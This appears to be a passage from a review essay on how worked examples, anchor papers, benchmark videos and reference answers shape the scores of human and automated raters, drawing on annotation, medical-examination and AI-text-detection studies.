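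Röttger and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and their figures show that annotators can agree closely without settling which label is correct. The kappas imply that one label, presumably "not hateful", made up about four fifths of the answers in each group. Majority votes on the earlier panels had split the same posts evenly between the two labels. The workers with detailed guidelines therefore contradicted those votes in at least about a third of their answers, while agreeing closely with one another. Neither set of labels is obviously right, since the earlier panels had only a brief definition.

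The experiment tested the guidelines as a whole, so it cannot show how much any examples contributed. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, came closer to isolating their effect by adding examples as a separate step. Two doctoral students classified passages in which reviewers had dismissed research papers on superficial grounds, such as calling the results unsurprising. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.31 with existing guidelines, 0.38 with fuller descriptions of the categories, and 0.52 when the researchers added an example for each category.

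New annotators who had not helped to write the guidelines showed a similar rise, from 0.32 to 0.36 and then 0.48. But both groups had more practice by the last round, which also used different passages, and no group worked without the examples. Purkayastha and colleagues chose the shortest passages as examples. These are quick to read but may help little with a long criticism that mixes several faults.

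### Whether disagreement is error or information

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two aims that are often confused in annotation projects. In prescriptive annotation, all annotators apply one standard set out in the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, annotators record their own views, and researchers keep the differences between them.

A single standard makes sense when someone has to act on the labels consistently. A social media company, for example, needs its moderation system to follow one policy, and Facebook's moderators reportedly had 300 pages of guidelines. Disagreement in such cases means that an annotator has misapplied the policy or that the policy has a gap. Outsiders can also read and challenge a written standard, which they cannot do with the private standards of anonymous workers. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they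 applied to each item, so that others can see the reason for each label.

Some disagreement comes from misunderstanding. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a comparison of experts, students, crowd workers and a language model, found systematic misinterpretations and concluded that parts of the guidelines were still ambiguous. Better guidelines can correct such errors, but they cannot cover every case. In *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), an interview study of data labelling for self-driving cars, one practitioner said that "edge cases defy standardisation" because each attempt to define them uncovers more exceptions.

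The opposing view is that many disagreements reflect real differences in values, which a single label erases. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, apply this argument to the preferences used to train chatbots. One person may value brevity and another empathy, and neither is making a mistake. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which people disagreed on more than 30% of items and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

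A common standard can also favour one group. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If the experts who score worked examples share that tendency, the examples could pass it on to every rater.

Supporters of this view point out that annotators often disagree systematically, in ways that random slips would not produce. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study in which people kept disagreeing about whether one sentence follows from another, even as researchers collected more ratings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separated the sources of variation in a case study and found that certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed.

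But systematic disagreement can also come from a shared misreading of the instructions. Many workers in DEXA's comparison group seem to have misunderstood trial outcomes in the same way, and preserving their labels as a legitimate point of view would be a mistake.

The reasons behind a label are better evidence of whether it is an error than the pattern of disagreement. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how people interpret the links between sentences, examined the cues behind each label to estimate how much of the variation was error. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) also does not assume from the outset that all variation is useful or that all of it is error. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out that low agreement does not necessarily mean the annotation is bad.

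Much of the dispute disappears once a project specifies what its ratings are for. When researchers train people to spot machine-written text, each passage has a known source, so two people who disagree cannot both be right. When a company enforces its own policy, it can reasonably use worked examples to remove differences of opinion. But if a company wants to learn what its users prefer, giving raters worked examples would influence the preferences it is trying to measure. Many rating forms combine judgements that have a correct answer with judgements of preference, for example by covering both factual accuracy and tone in one overall score.

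Röttger and colleagues estimate that descriptive annotation needs dozens or even hundreds of people to represent a population's views on a single item. One project they describe collected labels from 641 annotators, but for only 15 items. Xu and colleagues suggest a compromise based on courts, which issue one binding ruling but also publish dissenting opinions. A developer could train on one label and keep each rater's original answer. However, if the raters all study the same worked examples first, some of their disagreement may disappear before they give those answers.

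## Experiments on rating machine-generated text

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether worked examples help people judge AI outputs by asking raters whether a person or a machine wrote each passage. Researchers can mark these answers without an expert panel because they know the source of each passage. The machine-written passages came from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and has long since replaced, so the accuracy figures are dated. However, few other studies compare several ways of training people to judge AI text.

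### Three examples of GPT-3's writing

Clark and colleagues gathered human-written stories, local news articles and recipes, and used GPT-3 to generate passages of the same three kinds. Each passage was a little over 100 words long. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each judged five passages of one kind, rating each passage as "definitely human-written", "possibly human-written", "possibly machine-generated" or "definitely machine-generated".

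An untrained group of 390 workers had only brief instructions. Another 1,170 workers first went through one of three short trainings:

- Instructions told workers that repetition and factual errors were useful clues, and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
- Examples gave workers three practice passages. They guessed the source of each, then saw the correct answer and an explanation of the clues.
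- Comparison paired each practice passage with one from the other source that had the same opening. Workers guessed which was the machine's, then saw the same explanations.

| | No training | Instructions | Examples | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all passages | 50% | 52% | 55% | 53% |
| Correct, stories | 48% | 50% | 57% | 56% |
| Correct, news | 51% | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| Correct, recipes | 50% | 50% | 56% | 51% |
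| "Definitely" answers | 50% | 49% | 65% | 53% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.08 |

Only the workers given examples were significantly more accurate than the untrained group. The effect was 0.25 standard deviations, or one more correct answer in every 20 passages. None of the training methods produced a significant gain on stories, news or recipes alone. This is weak evidence that the gain was limited to certain kinds of text, because each group had only 130 workers per kind. Under the strict threshold that Clark and colleagues used, an effect of 0.25 had less than a one-in-five chance of reaching significance for any one kind of text.

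That five-point gain could have come just from workers saying "machine" more often, if they had been too reluctant to say it before. The published figures allow a check because half of the passages were by GPT-3 and half by humans. Untrained workers attributed 36% of GPT-3's passages and 35% of the human ones to a machine, so they could not tell the two apart. After the examples, the figures were 50% and 39%, so most of the change was real learning, although the workers had also become slightly more suspicious of human writing.

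The design leaves some doubt about whether the examples caused the improvement. The untrained group came from an earlier run of the experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign workers to training or no training at the same time. The examples also came with practice, feedback and explanations, any of which could have helped. Adding more text apparently did not help, since the comparison group saw the same three passages plus three more and scored slightly lower than the examples group.

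Confidence rose much more than accuracy. Workers with examples answered "definitely" 65% of the time, compared with 50% for untrained workers. If their "possibly" answers were right half the time, their "definitely" answers were right only about 58% of the time. Untrained workers were already overconfident, since they did no better than chance, but the examples made unjustified certainty more common. The written instructions had no such effect, so practising on three passages may have made workers feel more expert than they were.

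The examples also changed what workers looked for. Clark and colleagues sorted 150 comments from untrained workers and 150 from workers with examples. With examples, the share about a passage's content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and tone, fell from 47% to 33%. Comments about what machines can or cannot write fell from 28% to 18%. One untrained worker, for example, attributed a GPT-3 story to a human because its pirate wanted to be at home with his wife and son. Content was a better place to look for GPT-3's mistakes, but the small gain in accuracy suggests that workers still missed most of them.

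Agreement stayed very low, as expected with such low accuracy. Two workers who were each right 55% of the time and made independent mistakes would have an alpha of about 0.01. The highest alpha in the study, 0.11, came from workers who judged stories after reading instructions, and they were right exactly half the time.

### Longer practice with GPT-4o

Three examples may be too few for people to find out whether a new rule works. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts. In each pair, a person and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had each written a continuation of the same original text. Participants tried to pick the human-written one and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned them to learn the right answer after every pair or only at the end.

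Participants with immediate feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. Their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group did not improve. The feedback turned each pair into a worked example that gave a verdict without an explanation.

The two groups were about equally confident on average, at 4.2 and 4.3, but only the feedback group's confidence was justified. Participants without feedback made the most errors when they felt most certain, and at the top confidence level they were right less than half the time. A likely source of these errors is that participants tended to assume the more readable text was human, although they found GPT-4o's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. This is another error that raters shared, and feedback reduced it without eliminating it.

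Milička and colleagues drew each participant's pairs at random from a pool of 672, so no small set of examples could bias the whole group. Parmar and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy for question writers. The gain was larger than in Clark's experiment, which fits the idea that people need many examples. But the two studies also differed in language, model and participants, and choosing between two texts is easier than judging one alone.

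### When the examples come from an older model

All of Milička's texts came from GPT-4o, so participants may have learned the traits of only one model. Clark's untrained workers show how outdated ideas about AI can mislead people. Those who judged a mix of human and GPT-2 stories were right 62% of the time, but those who judged human and GPT-3 stories were right only 48% of the time, and many still expected machines to write badly. "Usually AI has terrible grammer," wrote one. Practice with GPT-2 passages could have reinforced this belief while newer models were making it useless.

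Ordinary experience with AI may keep some people's standards up to date. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five frequent users detected AI-written articles very accurately without training, while people without that experience did about as well as chance. However, Milička and colleagues found that people who used language models more often were no better at the task. The five experts were a selected group and judged articles, whereas Milička's participants read extracts of about 100 words. Using AI may also teach people little about its style unless they read its prose closely. Subject expertise does not seem to be enough. In one study included in the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

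Examples from an older model could cause two further problems for raters who score quality. The first is that the scale could be too easy. If the benchmark text for the top score is the best a model could write two years ago, most new outputs may deserve that score. Raters would then agree almost perfectly, but their scores could not show whether the latest version of the model was better than the one before.

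*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) reports this kind of ceiling in a rubric. Three Korean undergraduates scored 24 essays by four language models and six by school pupils. The models' essays averaged 71.8 out of 100 and the pupils' 53.4. All 72 ratings of the models' spelling and related conventions reached the maximum, as did 70 of 72 ratings of their register (whether the style suited the genre). These two criteria accounted for 45% of the models' lead but could not be used to tell the models apart. The pupils' essays scored highest, or tied for highest, on creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers barely agreed on those two criteria. The intraclass correlation for a single reader was below 0.19 for each, compared with 0.61 for the total score.

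The second problem is that examples from older models show the mistakes those models made. If every low-scoring example is repetitive or ungrammatical, raters may learn to check for repetition and grammar, then give a high score to a fluent answer with an invented fact. The experiments on machine-written text make this plausible, but their participants judged who wrote a passage, not how good it was. To test this, researchers could give one group of raters examples from an old model and another group examples from a new one, with experts scoring both sets of examples by the same standard.

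Developers could avoid both problems by using new examples for each new model. But then a rise in the average score might come from the new examples rather than the new model. Developers could measure how much the scale had moved by having raters score some of the same outputs with both the old and new examples.

### Scoring stories beside human-written ones

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) found that quality ratings of GPT-2's stories depend on what else raters see. Mechanical Turk workers scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to a prompt and likability. Some saw only GPT-2's stories, some only human-written ones, and others scored one of each side by side. Three English teachers also scored all the stories, the human-written ones first and GPT-2's a week later.

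The table shows how many points higher the human-written stories scored. For workers who saw only human-written stories, it uses the average of three groups that worked on different days.

| | Workers, separately | Workers, side by side | Teachers, separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance | 0.19 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Likability | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

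Side-by-side scoring brought the workers' results closer to the teachers'. The difference in grammar stayed near zero, as it should have, because GPT-2 generally wrote grammatical English. The human-written story was more like a reference translation than a worked example. It gave workers something to compare with GPT-2's attempt at the same prompt, but it had no score, and they had to rate it themselves.

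The gaps widened mainly because GPT-2's scores fell, which is a contrast effect. Its average for relevance dropped from 3.44 to 2.70, close to the teachers' 2.54. Its average for coherence dropped from 3.82 to 3.39, further from the teachers' 3.73. Contrast therefore helped workers tell the two kinds of story apart but made their coherence scores for GPT-2 less accurate, which matters when a system has to meet a fixed standard.

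Agreement did not improve. For GPT-2's stories, alpha was between 0.02 and 0.11 when workers saw them alone and between −0.04 and 0.10 when workers saw them alongside human-written stories. Many workers may not have read carefully enough to agree. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a task. Alpha alone would not have shown that the human-written stories made a difference.

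The teachers said they needed to rate 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, whereas most of the crowd workers rated only one or two. The teachers also had to readjust when they moved on to GPT-2's stories, which were much worse, and suggested that seeing both kinds together would have made this easier. Two of the teachers later discussed the stories on which they had disagreed most and came to agree on about 80% of them. Karpinska and colleagues recommended giving crowd workers practice tasks, but did not test this idea.

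### Current models

Few researchers have randomly assigned raters to different examples, practice or rubrics before having them rate the quality of current models' outputs. Recent projects usually give all raters the same preparation. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of chatbot advice, two raters first scored the same ten responses separately, then discussed every difference of two or more points on a scale from 0 to 3. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusions, annotators had to open the rubric page for each of seven qualities, where they could view an annotated example. They then rated practice cases and saw the correct answers with reasons. Both procedures follow sensible advice from older research, but neither study had a comparison group, so it is unclear how much the preparation helped.

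Raters can reach good agreement on current models when they share a rubric. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had 50 people with experience of AI tasks judge how models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 behaved under pressure, for instance when a user pushed them to drop an accurate criticism. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.73. Individual scores varied more on borderline cases (standard deviation 1.01 points) than on clear failures (0.33). Borderline examples helped Pradhan's image labellers and might also help people rating these conversations, but nobody has tested this.

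Training aimed at those disagreements could also go too far. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend practice rounds but warn against rigid definitions of concepts that people understand intuitively. They describe a study of television violence in which researchers pushed so hard for agreement that coders put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a classification the coders agreed on but few viewers would have accepted.

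### Rubric edits for automated raters

Researchers have tested examples more often on automated raters, which are language models that score other models' outputs, than on human raters. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) changed the rubrics for two automated raters, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The raters scored school essays and judged how well five language models had followed 50 instructions. The human scores came from existing datasets, so only the automated raters saw the edited rubrics.

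Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order pairs of items. Without ties, the formula is:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.5 means that they put 75% of pairs in the same order. Huynh and colleagues used a version of tau that adjusts for ties.

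The researchers tried rubrics that asked for one overall score and rubrics that split the judgement into several criteria. For the second type, they compared asking about all the criteria at once with asking about each separately. They then added background information and three examples: one high-scoring, one middling and one low-scoring.

| Change to the examples | Tau, GPT-4o | Tau, Llama 3.1 |
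|---|---|---|
| Essays, average of 13 separate criteria: three examples and background added | 0.552 to 0.604 | 0.603 to 0.598 |
| Essays on a general topic, overall score: 10 or more examples cut to three | 0.437 to 0.387 | 0.576 to 0.571 |
| Essays on a first source text, overall score: same cut | 0.695 to 0.687 | 0.700 to 0.699 |
| Essays on a second source text, overall score: same cut | 0.629 to 0.644 | 0.666 to 0.680 |
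| Following instructions, overall score: three examples added | 0.536 to 0.585 | 0.470 to 0.578 |
| Following instructions, separate questions: three examples added | 0.464 to 0.471 | 0.445 to 0.426 |

GPT-4o agreed more with people on all 13 essay criteria after the researchers added examples and background. Llama's agreement with people did not improve on average, and it fell significantly on three criteria. When raters judged how well models had followed instructions, adding examples produced no statistically significant changes, though the gains in the overall scores were large enough to justify a bigger test.

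The results may be mixed because some examples matched the rated items more closely than others. The example essays answered the same assignment as the essay under review, but the examples for instruction-following involved different instructions and therefore different questions. Explanations may also matter, since cutting the number of examples lowered GPT-4o's agreement on the two essay tasks whose examples came with explanations and raised it on the one whose examples had none. But the rubric for that third task was also the only one written for a specific assignment, which could equally explain the result.

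Another possible weakness in the choice of examples was that, in the essay task, the high-scoring example was strong on every criterion and the low-scoring one was weak on every criterion. Like Bouwer's benchmark texts, such examples give raters little help with essays of mixed quality.

Asking about one criterion at a time often mattered more than giving examples. In the instruction-following task, it raised GPT-4o's tau from 0.167 to 0.464 and Llama's from 0.166 to 0.445. When given all the questions at once, the models tended to answer "yes" to every one.

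Other studies of automated raters found clearer benefits from examples. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), removing three examples from an automated essay scorer's instructions cut its agreement with human scores, measured by weighted kappa, from 0.663 to 0.503 on one set of essays and from 0.638 to 0.508 on another. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added short examples to the criteria for grading AI-written research reports, such as the name of a study that a good report might cite. Agreement between experts and an automated grader rose by one to four percentage points on F1, a measure that combines missed and mistaken verdicts. But when a language model rewrote the criteria and added its own qualifications and examples, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points.

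### What automated raters can show about people

Automated raters make it easy to test many sets of examples. A researcher can have a model score an output after seeing a strong example, then score it again after seeing only a weak one. A human rater can't do this because they would remember the first example. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which the model is given a good example, a bad one, both, or one from an unrelated category. If an automated rater's scores differ widely between two sets, researchers have a reason to test those sets on people.

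If examples help a model predict human scores, they must contain some information about the standard behind those scores, but people may not pick it up. A model receives the examples again with every item and does not get tired, while a person may study them once and then rate for weeks. People also bring their own standards, like the doctors who kept their habits after training. Running one model many times also cannot show whether examples would make different people's ratings agree more.

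Higher agreement with human scores can include agreement with human mistakes. Huynh and colleagues took their example essays from the same collections as the human scores they used for testing. If the original raters undervalued short essays, the examples could have taught GPT-4o to do the same, and tau would have risen. This problem also arose in workplace trials when the same experts set the training standard and the test scores.

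Automated raters can still agree with careful human coders more closely than crowd workers do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models and crowd workers with human coders on texts from 14 research papers. The models came closer to the coders in 11 of the 14, with an average alpha of 0.33 compared with 0.20 for the crowd workers. But an automated rater can give scores similar to people's while identifying different faults. In Petrova and Burden's study, the automated rater's scores correlated at 0.84 with people's average scores, but when both marked which of the listed faults a conversation contained, the F1 between them was only 0.11. An example that corrects a model's reasoning about one fault may therefore not help a person who noticed a different one.

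## Experiments that change which examples raters see

To test whether the choice of examples matters, researchers give randomly assigned groups of raters different sets and have them all score the same outputs. The gap between two groups' average scores is then:

gap = (E₁ − E₂) + (S₁ − S₂)

E is how far a set of examples moves the scores, and S is the average severity of the raters who use that set. The quality of the outputs cancels out because both groups score the same ones. Random assignment makes S₁ and S₂ equal on average, but not in every experiment. If raters' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points on a six-point scale, chance would typically produce a gap between S₁ and S₂ of about 0.2 points with 20 raters per group. With five per group, as in Bouwer's comparison of two benchmark sets, the gap would be about 0.4 points.

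The design misses any bias that both sets share. If the top-scoring examples in both sets are all short, both groups may learn to prefer short answers, and their scores will match.

### Anchor papers from one grade or three

Bouwer's two sets of benchmarks came from similar pupils and produced similar scores. *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009) compared sets that differed more. Two groups of raters scored the same writing samples with the same rubric, but one group's anchor papers came from a single school grade and the other's came from three. The two groups gave different levels of scores and ranked the samples differently.

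A uniform shift in scores is easier to correct than a change in ranking. Suppose raters give two essays 6 and 4 with one set of anchors, and 5 and 3 with another. Adding a point to the second pair of scores removes the difference. But if raters using the second set give 4 and 5, the ranking reverses, and rescaling cannot determine which essay is better. A reward model learns only which output won, so only the reversed ranking would mislead it.

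The researchers presumed that the difference came from the anchor papers and not from one group of raters being more severe. Severity alone could not have changed the order. However, random error changes the order a little even when two groups use identical anchors, and one group may have contained more people who cared about something specific, such as spelling. A useful check is to correlate the two groups' scores and correct for random error. The corrected correlation between Bouwer's raters with benchmarks and those without was close to 1.

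One possible reason anchors from several grades change the order is that older pupils' work draws attention to qualities that younger pupils' work rarely shows, such as a well-organised argument. With a mixed set, however, a score can mean the same thing in every grade, and teachers can follow pupils' progress. A developer faces a similar choice between examples from one model and examples from several generations of models.

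### Doctors who had just watched good or poor trainees

In the best-known experiments of this kind, researchers varied which cases raters scored first and gave them no expert scores. In 2012 Peter Yeates, Kevin Eva and colleagues recruited 41 experienced doctors in England and Wales who assess trainees. They randomly assigned 20 to score videos of three good performances and 21 to score videos of three poor ones. Everyone then scored the same three borderline performances from 1 to 6. The doctors in the videos followed scripts written for each level, according to *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012), a University of British Columbia announcement.

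| Ratings of the borderline performances | After good performances | After poor performances |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Scores in the failing range | 55% | 24% |
| Scores in the passing range | 8% | 40% |

This is a contrast effect, and it is large for the trainees concerned. According to a summary in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022), what the doctors had just watched explained 24% of the variance in their scores, while their general severity explained 18%.

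Reversing the order of the videos had a similar effect. In *'You're certainly relatively competent'*, Yeates, O'Neill and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned consultant doctors to watch the same performances from best to worst or from worst to best. Scores averaged 2.97 in the best-first group and 3.50 in the worst-first group, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations. The gap was significant for good and borderline performances.

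The 2013 experiment also included a possible remedy. For each video, the doctors estimated what percentage of other first-year doctors would do better, which might have made them think about a typical trainee instead of the last one they saw. But the estimates showed the same bias, averaging 57% in the best-first group and 43% in the worst-first group. All the doctors made these estimates, so the experiment cannot show whether they weakened the contrast effect, only that they did not remove it. The doctors' confidence was unrelated to how strongly the order affected them.

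Neither experiment shows whether good performances lower later scores, poor ones raise them, or both. Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015), in *Relatively speaking*, could separate these effects because each performance was the first one that some of their 61 clinicians saw.

| Performance rated | Seen first | Seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 4.36 | 5.01, after a poor one |
| Borderline | 3.55 | 2.96, after a good one |

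A single earlier case was therefore enough to move scores in either direction. Contrast also widened the gap between the good performance and the borderline one, from 0.81 points when each came first to 2.05 points when each followed a contrasting case. But poor performances showed no clear contrast effect, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct all the scores.

The pattern of scores suggested that doctors compared each performance with an average of recent ones. If so, one unusual case has less influence as raters see more cases, as in the calculation from Parducci's range-frequency model.

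### What raters notice

The range-frequency model does not explain why the order changed in the anchor-paper study. The order may have changed because earlier cases affect which parts of a performance raters notice.

Gingerich, Schokking and Yeates, in *Comparatively salient*, looked for this in the written feedback from the 2015 experiment. They asked 45 people, mostly health professionals and students, to sort the comments on each performance by content. The sorters did not know which comments came from doctors who had already watched another performance. When doctors saw the borderline performance first, most described the trainee's questions about the patient's history as reasonably thorough. When they saw it after the good performance, which included a detailed history, only one doctor did so, and more criticised the trainee for disorganised yes-or-no questions.

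Worked examples could redirect raters' attention in the same way. After studying an answer with excellent citations, a rater may notice that the next answer has few citations and pay less attention to its sound reasoning. If another answer has good citations but weak reasoning, the example could reverse how the rater ranks the two.

The comments are imperfect evidence of what the doctors paid attention to, though. The doctors were writing feedback for a trainee, and a doctor who had already decided on a low score might have picked out faults to justify it. Gingerich and colleagues also could not tell whether the comments had become worse. A rater who notices a real weakness only because of an earlier case may be judging more accurately.

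### Contrast in real examinations

Scripted videos make the differences between trainees unusually clear. In *Are Examiners' Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?* (2015), Yeates, Moreau and Eva looked for the same pattern in records from a British assessment of new doctors and a set of Canadian admissions interviews. Candidates tended to score lower when the three before them had scored higher. This relationship explained up to 11% of the variance in scores, less than in the laboratory. Unlike Brewer's contrast effect, the relationship persisted after examiners had judged several candidates.

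The 2022 study by Yeates and colleagues found no contrast effect in a clinical examination for third-year medical students. Examiners scored videos between live students, so different examiners saw the same video after different students. Videos averaged 19.5 out of 27 after students who had done better than the one on screen, and 18.9 after students who had done worse. A contrast effect would have produced the opposite pattern, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. The results don't rule out a contrast effect of a little under one point.

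One likely reason is that the preceding students scored, on average, only about three points higher or lower than the one on screen. The examiners also had detailed criteria for the task and knew the correct diagnosis, which may have made them rely less on comparisons. Scoring and discussing benchmark videos several months earlier might also have protected them, but all the examiners had done this, so the study cannot show whether it helped.

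The examiners became stricter as the session went on. The same videos averaged 19.9 when shown early and 18.6 when shown late. Researchers who show worked examples at the start of a shift could mistake this kind of drift for the effect of the examples fading, unless another group rates the same outputs without seeing the examples.

### Search results

Companies and researchers test search engines by asking people to score how relevant each document is to a query. Researchers in this field call the contrast effect threshold priming. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) found that people who first saw documents of low relevance gave later documents higher scores than people who first saw moderately or highly relevant ones.

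Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested the same idea with language models that are now old. They used ten queries, such as "how long is life cycle of flea", and documents that people had already scored from 0 to 3. Each model received a batch that opened with four or eight documents, either all scored 0 or all scored 3. The rest of the batch was the same in both cases and contained only documents scored 2. The models were not shown these scores.

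The contrast effect is how many points lower a model scored the same documents after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones. The figures are averages of the published results over the ten queries.

| Model | Four opening documents, four rated | Four opening documents, eight rated | Eight opening documents, eight rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
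| Llama 2, 13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

The effect was large for the two OpenAI models, given that the scale was only three points wide. For the larger Llama model, it disappeared in longer batches and even reversed slightly. The effect also varied by query. On a question about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4o showed assimilation in two of the three settings, giving higher scores after highly relevant documents.

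In the longest batches, GPT-4o's average score should have been 2. It was 2.06 when the opening documents were irrelevant and 1.29 when they were highly relevant. The irrelevant documents did less harm because they happened to offset the model's strictness, but they could push a lenient model even further from the correct scores.

In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken the effect by telling models to adopt different personalities. An agreeable personality reduced it in all eight settings for two Llama 3 models, but in none of the eight for GPT-3.5. They did not measure accuracy. A smaller effect is not necessarily an improvement, because a model that gave every document the same score would show no priming.

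### Why scored examples may act differently

Most of these results go against insufficient adjustment, which predicts assimilation, and fit the range-frequency model better. Selective accessibility could explain why the examination with similar students showed no contrast, but this is weak support because the theory doesn't specify how different two cases must be to produce contrast.

Assimilation does occur in some related situations. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which people gave a second document a higher score if the first was highly relevant. In *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, Gardiner added essays with different numbers of errors in each half to the scripts for a statewide writing test. Raters formed an impression from the first half and rarely changed it, however good or bad the second half was. People may treat the start of an essay as evidence about the rest,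 but treat a separate essay as a point of comparison. Raters of long AI outputs could have the same problem, and it isn't clear that worked examples would prevent it.

A worked example also includes a score, which the earlier cases in these experiments did not. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, a set of experiments on rating faces, distinguishes contrast with the previous face from assimilation to the previous rating. With a worked example, an excellent answer marked 6 may make the next answer look poor, while the number 6 may pull the next answer's score up. The two effects could partly cancel, and which is stronger might depend on whether raters remember the answer or the number better.

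Scored examples also differ from cases raters see by chance because trainers can choose them to cover the whole scale, from weak work to strong, and experts can explain the scores. These explanations give raters a standard that does not depend on the last case they saw. Both differences should reduce contrast effects, but only testing such examples can confirm this.

### Benchmark videos as a remedy

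Some medical schools show examiners videos that experts have scored, shortly before an examination. If a recent case can shift an examiner's standard, a well-chosen one might shift every examiner to the same standard. Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, interviewed 16 examiners who had watched such videos. Those who scored the video before seeing the experts' score paid closer attention than those who saw the experts' score first. Examiners who disagreed with the experts either changed their own standard or decided that the experts were wrong. Edwards and colleagues warn that examples from the top and bottom of the scale could themselves cause contrast or assimilation.

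The examiners thought the videos had helped, but an earlier trial reported in *Video-based benchmarking* (Edwards, 2025) found no significant effect on how much examiners' scores varied.

Yeates, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability*, ran a larger trial with 171 examiners from 12 British medical schools. They randomly assigned 87 examiners to score two benchmark videos of students advising a patient with asthma. A panel had given one student 16 out of 27, a borderline fail, and the other 24. After scoring each video, examiners saw the panel's score and its reasons, and later discussed the videos with colleagues. The session took about 35 minutes. These examiners then scored a new borderline student and a new good one. The other 84 scored the new students without seeing the benchmarks first.

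The benchmarks did not make examiners' scores significantly more alike or bring them closer to the panel's. They did make examiners slightly more confident that they would agree with others.

Examiners with benchmarks recognised the borderline student as a fail more often than the control group did (37% compared with 21%). Yeates and colleagues see this as a useful gain, because an examiner's decision matters most when a student is close to the pass mark. But the benchmark group also failed the good student more often (11% compared with 6%), although that difference could be chance. The examiners may have learned where the pass mark was, or they may just have become stricter after watching an excellent student. The panel's scores for the borderline student ranged from 10 to 21 before they settled on 15, so the correct verdict is open to dispute.

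A second apparent benefit is less convincing. Among 60 examiners whose first score was far from the average, those who saw benchmarks later scored the borderline student closer to the average than the control group did. However, the control group's first score was for one of the two new students, while the benchmark group's was for a benchmark video. The researchers therefore classed some control examiners as outliers using the same scores they later used to measure distance from the average. They measured the benchmark group only on new scores, which would probably have been closer to the average even if the benchmarks had no effect.

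The trial compared one pair of benchmarks with none, so it cannot show how much the choice of videos mattered. A third group could have watched a borderline student and a very poor one, with scores and reasons from the same panel. If the benchmarks teach examiners the pass mark, both benchmark groups should fail the new borderline student about equally often. If contrast is responsible, examiners who have just watched the excellent student should fail the new borderline student more often than the third group does.

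## The dispute over reference translations

A reference answer ties a rater to one solution more closely than a worked example does, because the rater can compare the output with it phrase by phrase and may mark a phrase down just for being different. With a worked example, the rater still has to decide how its score applies to a different output. Machine translation is a good place to look for this bias, because most sentences have many correct translations and researchers can collect several of them.

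### Four references for the same translations

Fomicheva and Specia swapped references as other researchers swap worked examples. They gave each of their four references to a group of five judges, who scored the same 100 English translations of Chinese news sentences from 1 to 5. Five more judges, who could read Chinese, compared the translations with the original sentences.

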